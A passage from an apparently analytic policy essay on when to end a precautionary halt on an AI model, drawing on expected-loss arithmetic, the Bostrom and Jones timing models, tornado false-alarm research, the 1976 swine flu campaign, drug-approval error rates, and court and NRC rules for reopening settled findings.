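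- **End the halt now.** The expected loss is 0.069 × 240, or 16.6 units.
- **Keep it for the full 12 months.** The expected loss is 0.931 × 12, or 11.2 units.
- **Spend a month on a third retest and follow the result.** The expected loss is 5.3 units. Of this, 0.93 is the month's delay, 3.31 is the risk that a dangerous model passes, and 1.02 is the risk that a harmless one fails and stays halted for the other 11 months.

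The retest is the best option, and would still be worth doing if it took almost eight months. If it comes back negative, p falls to 1.6%, and ending the halt at once has an expected loss of 3.9 units. A fourth retest lasting a month would reduce this to 2.7, and would be worth doing if it took no more than about ten weeks. A fifth would not be worth even a month's wait, because by then the expected loss from ending the halt would be less than the loss from the delay.

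The 4.8% cut-off therefore applies when no better evidence is expected. If a quick and informative test is available, reviewers should sometimes wait for it even when p is already below the cut-off. At p = 60%, a retest makes sense only as the first of a series, since even a negative result would leave p at 25% and the halt in place.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about when to launch AI that far surpasses people. If tests can reveal how risky a system is, he argues, developers need a policy for responding to the results rather than a fixed launch date. In his model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80%. A single pass barely distinguishes the two, but repeated failures identify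 a very dangerous system. Even these weak tests improve the expected outcome, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by reducing the risk at launch.

### The case for a low cut-off

The main argument for strongly favoring a halt is that some harms are irreversible. A halted model still exists, and its developer can release it later if new evidence clears it. If thieves copy a dangerous model, or attackers use it to start an epidemic, no later finding will undo the damage. A wrongful resumption may also harm people who never used the model and had no say in the decision.

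This argument depends on the assumption that waiting is fairly harmless. A National Academies discussion of uncertain risks lists the assumptions behind this kind of caution, including that it forgoes no significant benefits and that regulators can eliminate a suspected hazard without creating significant new risks. Critics of long halts dispute both assumptions.

They can also object that a large enough L makes the evidence irrelevant. If L is a million times C, the cut-off is about one in a million. A model that starts at 60% would need ten independent negative retests in a row to get below that, which probably no developer could arrange. The rule would also halt almost every new model before anyone had tested it, because nobody could honestly put the chance of a crossing below one in a million.

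One reply is that L must include only the harm that the halt would prevent, multiplied by its probability. L is then large but limited for a model that is good at breaking into software. The reply is weaker when the feared harm is human extinction, because even a small chance of extinction makes L enormous.

But C can then be enormous too, because anyone who counts the whole human future in L has to count it in C as well. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that delaying very advanced AI gives people more time to make it safe but prolongs their exposure to other dangers, such as engineered organisms, that such AI might help to control. Delay reduces the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with the others.

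Bostrom also worries that a halt meant to be brief may never end, because each time the date for resuming arrives, the people in charge have a reason to wait a little longer. A cut-off chosen in advance would make repeated extensions harder, although officials could still revise their estimate of L.

### Growth, deaths and delay

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue with AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction. In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that carries the same risk of extinction every year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

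As a simplified example, suppose AI raises consumption by 6% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile only if people value a year of life at less than six times their annual consumption. As people get richer, they care less about consuming more, so that multiple rises. Eventually it passes six, and they should stop. Two people who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about a halt because they value extra wealth differently.

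According to Bostrom, Jones also found that the planner should accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates. Lives are then at stake on both sides. In his own paper, Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, many from ageing and disease, and argues that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, so any risk below 97% would be acceptable by this measure. This limit depends almost entirely on the assumed gain. If people would have 60 years left instead of 1,400, it would be 33%.

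A halt normally delays a launch, so Bostrom's model of timing is more relevant. In this model, safety work reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year, while people keep dying at the present rate. Rearranging his formula gives the level of risk at which it is best to stop waiting:

| Annual reduction in risk | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
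| 10% | 19% | 8 months |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety work is very slow, and a short wait is enough if the work is very fast. This is also a reason to attach a programme of tests and safety work to any halt, because a halt has the same drawbacks even if nobody learns anything during it.

These results drew strong criticism. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent". Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that its main models count only people already alive. He acknowledges that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be right if they reduce extinction risk and future generations count too.

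People may also overreact to small changes in such models. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's model to cover pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error had caused the code to miss the best solution in some cases. With the corrected code, the best solution in some of those cases was to pause.

Halting one model would probably cause far fewer deaths through delay than Bostrom's daily figure suggests. If a halt caused a one-month delay in treatments that would prevent 1% of all deaths, about 51,000 more people would die. But researchers can usually keep working with other models, and Bostrom notes that new medicines must go through long clinical trials. The deaths from delay belong in C and are as irreversible as those in L, but they don't show that C and L are equal.

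### If rivals go ahead

A halt prevents less harm if another developer is about to release an equally dangerous model. Suppose there is a 75% chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway. The halt then prevents only a quarter of the loss, so L falls from 20 times C to 5 times C and the cut-off rises from 4.8% to 16.7%. Two negative retests would be enough to end the halt. The cut-off rises further if C grows because the halted developer loses its lead.

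The developer that goes ahead may also be the one least worried about the danger. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Bostrom similarly says that one way a pause could backfire is by shifting work to less scrupulous developers.

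One reply is that two dangerous models are usually worse than one, because attackers have more to choose from and defenders have more to watch. The argument is also self-fulfilling. If two developers each ignore most of the harm because each expects the other to cause it anyway, both will resume, even though neither would have resumed alone. Reviewers should therefore discount L only if they have evidence about a particular rival, and should check whether that rival would also halt if asked.

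Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead taking extra precautions. This pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. He estimates that current leads are only a few months, so it can't last long.

### How often regulators' alarms prove false

The decision rule needs a starting value for p, and the record of earlier alarms might help to provide one. In a review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases in which somebody had accused regulators of overreacting to a risk to health or the environment. They counted a case as a false positive only if the authorities had acted and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases qualified:

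- the warning label on saccharin
- the US campaign to vaccinate everyone against swine flu in 1976
- the FDA's reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs in food
- a US decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a crop disease destroyed much of the harvest.

Of the other 84, Hansen and Tickner judged 28 to be real risks and 32 to be unresolved. In 11 cases, no regulator had acted. In seven, critics had considered only some of the dangers, and in six, the dispute was about trading one risk for another. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are rare and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions.

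The four false positives among the 88 cases don't give an error rate for regulators, because the cases came from a literature of complaints and don't represent all regulations. The rate also depends on the unresolved cases. Of the 88, 64 were real risks, false positives or unresolved. If every unresolved risk turned out to be real, 6% of the 64 would be false positives, but if none did, 56% would be. Cyclamate, saccharin's banned rival, is one of the unresolved cases.

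The standard for a "real" risk may also have been too low. The 88 cases first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that the article labelled many uncertain risks as real without evidence of actual or potential harm. For example, it treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but are confident that genuine false positives are few.

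They also suggest that regulators can catch unnecessary measures quickly, but two of their four cases are evidence against this. The saccharin label lasted until 2000, and the FDA approved no new uses of food irradiation from the late 1960s until the early 1980s. Both cases support another of their points, that a false positive does less harm when people have good alternatives.

The 1976 swine flu campaign shows how a precaution can be reasonable and still turn out to be unnecessary. That January, a new strain of flu made 12 soldiers ill at a New Jersey base, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for vaccines. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. The government had to pay for the vaccine whether or not the flu came back, so the cut-off here is C / L. Assuming the vaccine would have prevented the whole loss, the campaign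 was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above about 2% using the 1957 loss, or 3.5% using the 1968 loss.

The flu never returned. About 40 million people had the vaccine, and by mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was more common among vaccinated people. Lawsuits and compensation brought the cost to roughly $224 million, which would put the cut-off at about 3% to 6% even before counting the deaths.

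The officials' treatment of new evidence is harder to defend. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The advisory committee never seriously discussed this, apparently because some members thought that distributing the vaccine would then take too long. British researchers later gave the virus to six volunteers. Four developed minor symptoms and two developed none. The scientists running the campaign knew about this result and continued. Storing the vaccine might have been the wrong choice, but the officials needed to weigh the harm a delay could cause against the value of better evidence.

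### Error rates in drug approval

Medicines regulators can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. Researchers usually design trials so that an ineffective drug has no more than a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that limit should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases. They used US data on the harm each disease does to estimate how harmful each mistake would be, then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm.

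For pancreatic cancer, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than usual. An earlier version of the work, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, also gave 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. The limits differ because of what patients stand to lose. Someone who will soon die without treatment loses far more by missing a good drug than by trying a useless one.

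These percentages correspond to the 20% chance, in the example above, that a dangerous model passes a single retest, not to p. To see the difference, suppose half of all new drugs work and a trial passes 80% of the ones that work. If ineffective drugs have a 25% chance of passing, 24% of approved drugs will be ineffective, compared with 3% if that chance is at the usual limit of 2.5%.

Halts could likewise use different standards for different dangers. A test for cyberattack capability might reasonably wrongly clear dangerous models more often than a test for biological weapons capability, if defenders can repair software faster than doctors can contain an epidemic. But the drug figures don't apply to AI. A drug's side effects mostly harm patients who hoped to benefit from it, whereas a dangerous model can harm anyone. Isakov and colleagues could also use national disease statistics, and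 no comparable statistics exist for AI misuse.

Decision-makers may not weigh the two mistakes as the public would. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary on the drug research, argues that the FDA has an incentive to be too slow, because newspapers can name the victims of a bad drug, while people who die waiting for a good one lie in "an invisible graveyard". An official who ends a halt wrongly would face similar blame. If that made the official treat L as 100 times C when it was really 20 times C, the cut-off would be 1% instead of 4.8%. The official would then keep the halt after three negative retests, with p at 1.6%, even if no further test was possible. A developer eager to sell the model would err in the other direction. If both had to publish their estimates of p, C and L, outsiders could at least see which estimates differed.

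## What a reversal does to the credibility of later warnings

People who remember a reversal may take the next warning less seriously, even if it is right. Evaluators may also wait for stronger evidence before they issue another warning, because they remember being criticized for the last one.

Some loss of confidence is reasonable, because a reversal is evidence of how often the evaluator is wrong. If an evaluator has been right in 80 of 100 findings, one more mistake lowers its success rate from 80% to 79%. If it has been right in four of five, one more mistake lowers the rate from 80% to 67%. AI developers have made few findings, so early mistakes matter a lot. Losing more confidence than the record justifies does harm.

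The effect on later warnings also depends on whether people lose trust in the test, the staff who ran it, or halts in general. If a test was contaminated, people should doubt other findings based on it, but not necessarily the staff. If the staff ignored signs of contamination, all their findings are in doubt. Someone who trusts both the staff and the tests may still turn against halts in general after seeing the harm a mistaken one did.

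### False alarms about tornadoes

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used this variation to look for a "cry wolf" effect. It found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The study controlled for other influences on casualties but did not measure whether people had taken shelter.

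For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of 17 counties, usually within a month of a tornado or a warning there. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of warnings that were false reduced the odds of acting by about 18%. Yet residents had little idea what that share was in their county. On a ten-point scale of how often false alarms happened, 65% chose one or two, although more than half of all warnings were false in most of the areas.

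Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) found, in surveys of more than 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states, that the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they reported taking action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

The surveys by Lim and colleagues were large enough to detect an effect of the size that Trainor and colleagues reported. Their margins of error allow the odds of responding to a warning to fall by at most about 6% for every ten-percentage-point rise in the false-alarm rate. The disagreement must therefore have some other cause. Trainor and colleagues had many respondents but only 17 counties, and the storms ranged from no tornado at all to very violent ones. If the counties with few false alarms had the worst storms, the storms could explain why more people took shelter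 there. Lim and colleagues surveyed the Southeast, where nearly 90% of warnings were false in the average respondent's county, and a few more false alarms may make no difference to people already used to them.

A moderate cry-wolf effect therefore seems possible, but the evidence for it is inconsistent. We can also learn little about reversals from these studies, because the National Weather Service has no official way of telling the public that a warning was false, or why. Obeying a tornado warning takes little effort, while a developer that halts can lose weeks of sales.

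### An experiment with icy roads

An experiment can vary the false-alarm rate while holding constant the other things that differ between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide whether to salt a town's roads on simulated winter nights. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the details. Salting cost $1,000 and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile if the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. A computer aid advised the students when to salt. LeClerc varied how likely a freeze had to be before the aid recommended salting, and gave some students the probability as well as the advice.

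LeClerc analysed the results of 354 students, including a control group that saw only a temperature forecast. Over 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing, the students who received advice had these experiences:

| Chance of a freeze at which the aid advised salting | False alarms, as a share of warnings | Freezes without a warning | Trust (1 to 6), advice only | Trust (1 to 6), advice and probability |
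|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Students generally trusted the aid more when it gave fewer false alarms, but they did not always follow its advice more often. Average trust was highest at the 40% setting, yet the advice had no overall effect on how often students took the recommended action. At that setting, the aid also missed 11 of the 18 freezes. An evaluator that becomes more cautious about issuing findings could likewise gain trust while missing most of the dangerous models.

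Raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly improve trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. At the 20% setting, telling students the probability significantly improved their decisions and made them more likely to follow the advice, but the rise in trust fell just short of statistical significance.

All four false-alarm rates were high, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when a usually reliable source makes its first mistake. Another of LeClerc's experiments gives some reason for concern, because students who first saw a run of poor forecasts did not regain their trust after the forecasts improved.

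### The 1976 swine flu campaign

The US vaccination campaign against swine flu resembles a halt more closely, because officials made a single, expensive national decision on uncertain evidence. After the first soldiers fell ill at the New Jersey base, blood tests showed that the virus had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits. The virus appeared to be related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it.

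In 1976, the government's vaccine advisers concluded only that a swine flu pandemic was possible. Sencer and Millar (2006) describe in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* how this caution got lost. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) had played down the comparison with 1918, but a departmental official raised it in a memo to the White House. President Ford then announced the vaccination campaign at a press conference with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the country's most famous vaccine scientists. Sencer and Millar think this was a mistake because it made the campaign look political, and they warn that a presidential initiative is harder to change or stop. Sencer has a personal stake in this account because he ran the CDC at the time and lost his job afterwards.

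By their count, the campaign vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. On 16 December, health officials suspended it because of a possible link between the vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. Their press release described the suspension as a pause while they investigated, but the campaign never restarted. In February, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, allowed people at high risk to get a vaccine against a different flu strain, and dismissed Sencer.

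The pandemic did not arrive, and the vaccine may have made some people ill. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review of public doubts about vaccines, estimates about one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 in all. Sencer and Millar argue that protection against the flu would have far outweighed this risk if the virus had spread. If the vaccine had been harmless, the false alarm would mainly have wasted money. A wrongful halt could also do harm, for instance if a hospital lost a model it relied on, and people might blame the evaluator more for that harm than for the mistaken finding.

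The publisher's summary of *The Swine Flu Affair*, the official review by Neustadt and Fineberg, refers to a "progressive loss of credibility for public health authorities". Much of the damage seems to have come before the vaccination program was suspended. Newspapers reported that the program cost $1.9 billion when it cost $137 million. Vaccine makers demanded protection from lawsuits, which suggested to the public that the vaccine was unsafe. Three elderly people died after being vaccinated at the same clinic, and the press coverage was frantic, although investigators found no link. We therefore can't tell how much of the lost trust was due to the reversal itself.

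It is also unclear whether the episode made officials slower to act. Krause (2006), in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, recalls that the public and many scientists accused them of overreacting. Krause directed the government's institute for infectious diseases, and when AIDS appeared in 1981, critics accused him of doing too little. This is what one would expect if the false alarm had made officials timid, but Krause doesn't say it influenced him, and AIDS was a very different disease.

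### When nobody corrects a finding

Visible corrections can make an evaluator's remaining findings more credible, provided that people believe the reviews are honest. Suppose 75% of the evaluator's findings are right. If every review upholds the finding, a reviewed finding is still only 75% likely to be right, so the review adds no information. If reviews instead withdraw 60% of the wrong findings and, by mistake, 2% of the right ones, a finding that survives is 88% likely to be right.

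The people who made a finding have reasons to resist correcting it. If they withdraw it, they may lose their reputation or, as Sencer did, their job. They may also sincerely believe they were right. Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar still thought the government had "wisely opted to put protection of the public first", although they accepted that the decision to start vaccinating deserved serious debate. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Edwin Kilbourne, who had urged vaccination in 1976, defended his "unyielding position" as the best use of the science available at the time. They may be right that the decision was reasonable, but that doesn't settle whether new evidence should have changed it.

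Califano tried to separate what had happened from who was to blame. He asked Neustadt and Fineberg, who had not run the campaign, to look for lessons "for the future, not of fault in the past". But he had just dismissed the CDC's director, so he may not have convinced other officials that they could safely admit mistakes.

Pressure to avoid false alarms can also lead to more missed dangers. Lim and colleagues note that forecasters put more emphasis on avoiding false tornado warnings after 2012. The false-alarm ratio fell, but so did the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about. An AI evaluator that expects humiliation for every withdrawn finding could likewise make fewer findings.

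A developer that judges its own model has an incentive to reverse a finding that the model crossed a halt threshold, so it can lose trust even when it promptly admits a mistake, unless others can check its reasons.

### Explaining a correction

Some evidence suggests that people care why an alarm was false. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, including a few who thought the forecasters had lied. However, a person's definition did not predict whether they had taken protective action, so a good explanation of a reversal might improve an evaluator's reputation without changing how people respond to its next finding.

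People may also be more forgiving than evaluators fear. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, 58% of respondents said a false tornado alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said it would make them second-guess those warnings. Relief and gratitude rose more than any other emotion. However, the question was hypothetical, and a developer that has lost a month's sales has less cause for relief than people who have escaped a tornado.

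A correction should at least say which test failed and which other findings relied on it. A good retraction notice in a scientific journal similarly identifies the faulty result and gives the reason, so readers know what to stop relying on and don't need to distrust everything else in the journal. This is a reason to expect specific corrections to limit the loss of trust, but it doesn't prove that they do. Sakana AI withdrew its inflated speed-up claims within days and explained the fault, but nobody appears to have measured whether people trusted its next announcement.

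Correcting a false positive quickly means fewer people act on it. For as long as saccharin kept its warning label, consumers had an official reason to worry about a risk that probably didn't exist.

### Stating the doubt at the outset

An evaluator can also prepare people for a reversal by stating a probability when it first announces a finding. If it says there is a 60% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, a later result that clears the model is no surprise and doesn't contradict the announcement, as it would if the evaluator had said flatly that the model had crossed. People can then judge the evaluator on its whole record, because about six in ten of its 60% findings should turn out to be right. But there are so few findings about AI models that a useful record would take years to build.

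The road-salting experiment supports including a probability in warnings, and Ugarov (2023) estimates that tornado warnings with probabilities would reduce expected deaths. His figures are projections because the National Weather Service was still planning such warnings at the time.

Seeing a low probability can make people too relaxed. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, students who saw that the chance of a freeze was around 17% to 23% salted the roads less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast, even though salting was the better choice. Adding explicit advice helped. This is a serious concern for halts, which can be justified at a probability of 5% or less if the possible harm is great enough. An evaluator that announces a 5% chance of a crossing should therefore say that it is halting the model and explain why such a small chance is enough.

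Announcing a retest date at the outset would make a reversal look like a planned outcome. The officials who suspended the swine flu campaign said they would investigate but set no public date for a decision, and the suspension became permanent by default. With a public date, the people affected know when to expect new evidence, and an evaluator can't avoid the question without missing the deadline. However, a fixed date may pressure evaluators to finish a weak retest on time. They can reduce that pressure by saying in advance that the halt will continue if the retest is inconclusive.

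## How courts reopen settled findings on new evidence

Reopening a case on new evidence may let a court correct a mistake, but it also makes the court's decisions less dependable. Courts in most legal systems treat a judgment as final once the time for appeal has passed, and reopen it only under narrow conditions.

Finality has practical value. The winner of a lawsuit can spend the money or build on the land without fear of another trial. Witnesses forget and documents disappear, so a second trial may be less accurate than the first. Both sides prepare more carefully if they expect only one hearing, and a loser who could keep trying would eventually win by luck. *Brown v Dean*, a 1909 case cited in *Conditions for new evidence on appeal*, gave the broader reason that litigation must end in the interest of society as a whole.

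The drawback is that some wrong judgments stand. This is harder to accept when an innocent person is in prison than when someone has lost money, and the rules partly reflect the difference.

### The main tests

In US civil cases, a court may release a party from a final judgment under Rule 60(b)(2), which Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* reproduces. The party must have newly discovered evidence that it could not, with reasonable diligence, have found in time to ask for a new trial, normally within 28 days of the judgment. After that, the party must request release within a reasonable time and no more than a year after the judgment.

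For federal crimes, Rule 33 allows a judge to grant a convicted defendant a new trial "if the interest of justice so requires". *Grounded on Newly Discovered Evidence* (2019) gives the time limits as three years after the verdict for newly discovered evidence and 14 days for any other ground. The rule doesn't define "newly discovered" or specify how strong the evidence must be, so courts have added conditions that go back to an 1851 Georgia case. The defendant must have learned of the evidence after the trial and must not have missed it through carelessness. The evidence must also do more than repeat earlier evidence or challenge a witness's honesty, and it must be likely to produce an acquittal. Prosecutors have no equivalent, because the US Constitution forbids a second trial after an acquittal.

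The leading English test comes from *Ladd v Marshall* (1954), a dispute over £1,000 that Mr Ladd said he had paid before a sale fell through. Mr Marshall's wife told the trial court that she couldn't remember what had happened, but after divorcing him she said that she could. The Court of Appeal refused to hear her new evidence. Lord Justice Denning said that new evidence could be admitted only if the party could not have obtained it for the trial with reasonable diligence, it would probably have an important influence on the result, and it was apparently credible. Mrs Marshall's evidence failed the third condition because she was admitting that she had lied to the first court. 3PB's *Cache in the attic* (2026), a note by English barristers, quotes a description of *Ladd* as "powerful persuasive authority", so judges still start from its conditions but need not apply them mechanically.

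The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, can revise a judgment under Article 61 of its Statute. The applicant must have discovered a fact that would have been decisive and that neither it nor the Court knew at the time of the judgment. The applicant's ignorance must not have been due to negligence. The Court reconsiders the judgment only if it first finds that the application meets these conditions. It can also require the applicant to comply with the old judgment in the meantime.

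All four tests require evidence that is new, that diligence would not have found earlier, and that would probably matter to the result. Three of them set a fixed deadline for asking:

| Test | Effect the new evidence must have | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 60(b)(2), US civil cases | Would probably have changed the outcome, as courts read the rule | A reasonable time, at most one year after the judgment |
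| Rule 33, US federal crimes | Would probably lead to an acquittal, as courts read the rule | Three years after the verdict |
| *Ladd v Marshall*, England | Probably an important influence, though not necessarily decisive | The ordinary time for an appeal, which the court can extend |
| Article 61, ICJ | A decisive factor | Six months after the discovery and ten years after the judgment |

### Newness and diligence

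Evidence that becomes available after a trial is not always new. In *United States v. Owen* (FindLaw), a jury convicted three men of drug offences. One of them, Samuels, had used his right not to testify, but at his own sentencing hearing he made statements that appeared to clear Owen. The trial judge granted Owen a new trial. The appeal court reversed the decision because Samuels was describing his direct dealings with Owen, so Owen had known before the trial, or should have known, what Samuels could say.

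Refusing to count Samuels's testimony as newly discovered may seem harsh, because Owen could not have made Samuels testify. The argument for refusing is that an already convicted co-defendant has little to lose by lying for a friend. US courts disagree, and the federal appeals court in Boston has allowed such testimony to count as newly discovered.

The diligence condition stops a party from counting on a second chance to present its evidence. In 2002, the English Court of Appeal refused new evidence in *Dennis Pritchard Evans v Tiger Investments Limited, David John Moore* because the party could have obtained it for the trial, and the judges saw no injustice between the two sides that would justify an exception.

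English courts are more willing to order a new trial when the winner may have cheated. In *Hamilton v Brodie Brittain Racing Ltd* (1995), the defendant had claimed at trial that some invoices were forged but had brought no forensic evidence. He lost, and then produced evidence strongly suggesting that he had been right. The trial judge refused a new trial because the defendant had not shown that he couldn't have obtained this evidence in time. The Court of Appeal ordered one anyway, and Lady Justice Butler-Sloss said courts should apply the diligence condition less strictly in cases of alleged fraud. Otherwise a forger would keep benefiting from the forgery because the victim had been slow to prove it.

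### The likely result and the deadline

New evidence also has to bear on something the judgment depended on. *Motion to Set Aside* (Garbolino, 2022) summarises a US civil case in which the court denied a Rule 60(b) motion because it raised no dispute about any fact that mattered to the outcome.

Deadlines often depend on whether the evidence counts as new. A convicted defendant has three years to file if the judge accepts that it does, but otherwise only 14 days, which have usually long passed. The federal appeal court in Philadelphia upheld the dismissal of many of a defendant's claims for this reason in *Cvjeticanin* (also on FindLaw).

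Meeting the deadline doesn't make up for a weakness in the evidence. Walter Forbes, the former chairman of Cendant, asked for a new trial one day before the three-year deadline, according to the judgment on FindLaw. He relied on testimony from a former chief financial officer who had refused to testify at his trial. The court that had ruled against Owen ruled against Forbes on the same ground.

Fixed deadlines work less well for continuing orders than for judgments that end once someone has paid, because a mistaken prohibition does harm for as long as it stays in force. Rule 60(b)(5) therefore allows a US court to lift a continuing order when enforcing it "is no longer equitable", without the one-year limit. But the Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Flores* (2009) that a party can't use this provision to argue that the original order was legally wrong, and must show that the facts or the law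 have since changed significantly. An open-ended halt on an AI model resembles a continuing order more than an award of damages.

### Revision at the International Court of Justice

The ICJ appears never to have admitted an application for revision. Article 60 of its Statute makes its judgments "final and without appeal" (quoted in Mujuzi, *The International Court of Justice's Jurisdiction to Review Its Judgments*). Geiß (2003) notes that the Court had until then ruled on revision only once, in 1985, when it unanimously rejected a request from Tunisia. Tunisia had relied on a Libyan government decision about the boundary of an oil concession. The Court held that Tunisia could have obtained the decision earlier with ordinary diligence, and that the decision would not have changed the outcome.

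The International Court of Justice (ICJ) rejected two more requests for revision in 2003. One concerned its 1996 ruling that it could hear Bosnia's claim that Yugoslavia had violated the Genocide Convention. Yugoslavia joined the United Nations as a new member in November 2000 and applied for revision the following April. It argued that its admission revealed that it had not been a member in 1996, so the Court had lacked jurisdiction over it. The Court rejected the request by ten votes to three in *Application for Revision of the Judgment of 11 July 1996* (2003). Article 61 covers facts that existed at the time of the judgment but were unknown, and the admission happened four years later. Yugoslavia's claim about its earlier status did concern 1996, but the majority regarded it as a legal conclusion drawn from later events, not a fact.

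On 11 September 1992, a chamber of the International Court of Justice drew part of the border between El Salvador and Honduras along the present course of a river. El Salvador applied for revision of the judgment on 10 September 2002, a day before the ten-year limit. It offered technical and historical studies to show that the river had once suddenly left an older bed, along with copies of old charts from a library in Chicago. The chamber rejected the application by four votes to one (International Court of Justice, 2003). The 1992 judgment had relied on El Salvador's own conduct in the nineteenth century, so the border would have been the same even if the river had moved.

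In 2017, Malaysia asked the International Court of Justice to revise a judgment that had given an island to Singapore. It cited documents from British archives, but withdrew the application in 2018 before the Court ruled.

Three decisions are too few to prove that the test is impossible to pass. States usually search their archives thoroughly before the first hearing, which leaves little to discover later. Still, it is hard for a fact to be both decisive and one that nobody could have been expected to find, because a diligent state looks hardest for the facts most likely to decide the case.

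### Reopening a nuclear licensing record

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) deals with technical evidence of a kind that few courts see. People who object to a reactor licence can contest it at a hearing, but once the hearing record has closed, they can add evidence only under 10 CFR 2.326. According to eCFR's *Motions to reopen* (text as of July 2026), the request must be timely, concern a significant safety or environmental issue, and show that "a materially different result" would have been likely if the agency had considered the evidence from the start.

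The applicant also has to support the request with sworn statements from experts or people who know the facts, and explain separately how the request meets each condition. This makes it easier to see which conditions a weak request fails to meet.

The timeliness condition has an exception that lets the judges consider "an exceptionally grave issue" even if the applicant raises it late. None of the four court tests contains such an exception in its text. The difference makes sense because refusing late evidence about a reactor mainly harms people who live nearby and had no part in the delay, whereas refusing it in a private lawsuit mainly harms the party that was slow.

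The rule is still hard to meet in practice. An opponent of Entergy's application to keep running the Vermont Yankee reactor tried to reopen the record over safety-related electrical cables that were underground or hard to reach. A licensing board found the request neither timely nor likely to change the result, and the Commission refused to review that decision (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2011).

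The NRC has since extended its reopening rule to late objections in cases that are still open. A 2025 executive order requires the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and late objections could make it miss that deadline. In March 2026, the agency's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* proposed holding objections filed after a set date to the standards for reopening, so that only critical issues could enter a case late. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* reports that the final rule, published on 3 November, keeps this requirement for late objections that raise new issues. The rule applies to cases that the agency announces from 3 December 2026. The test for reopening a finished decision can therefore also protect a deadline, but it gives opponents of a licence less time to find evidence before the stricter standard applies.

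### New analysis of old evidence

Courts are often reluctant to treat reanalysis of existing data as new evidence, yet much scientific correction involves no new observations. For example, Martínez disputed GPT-4's ranking on the bar exam by comparing the same score with a different group of candidates, and METR lowered its estimates for several AI models after finding a fault in its own statistics.

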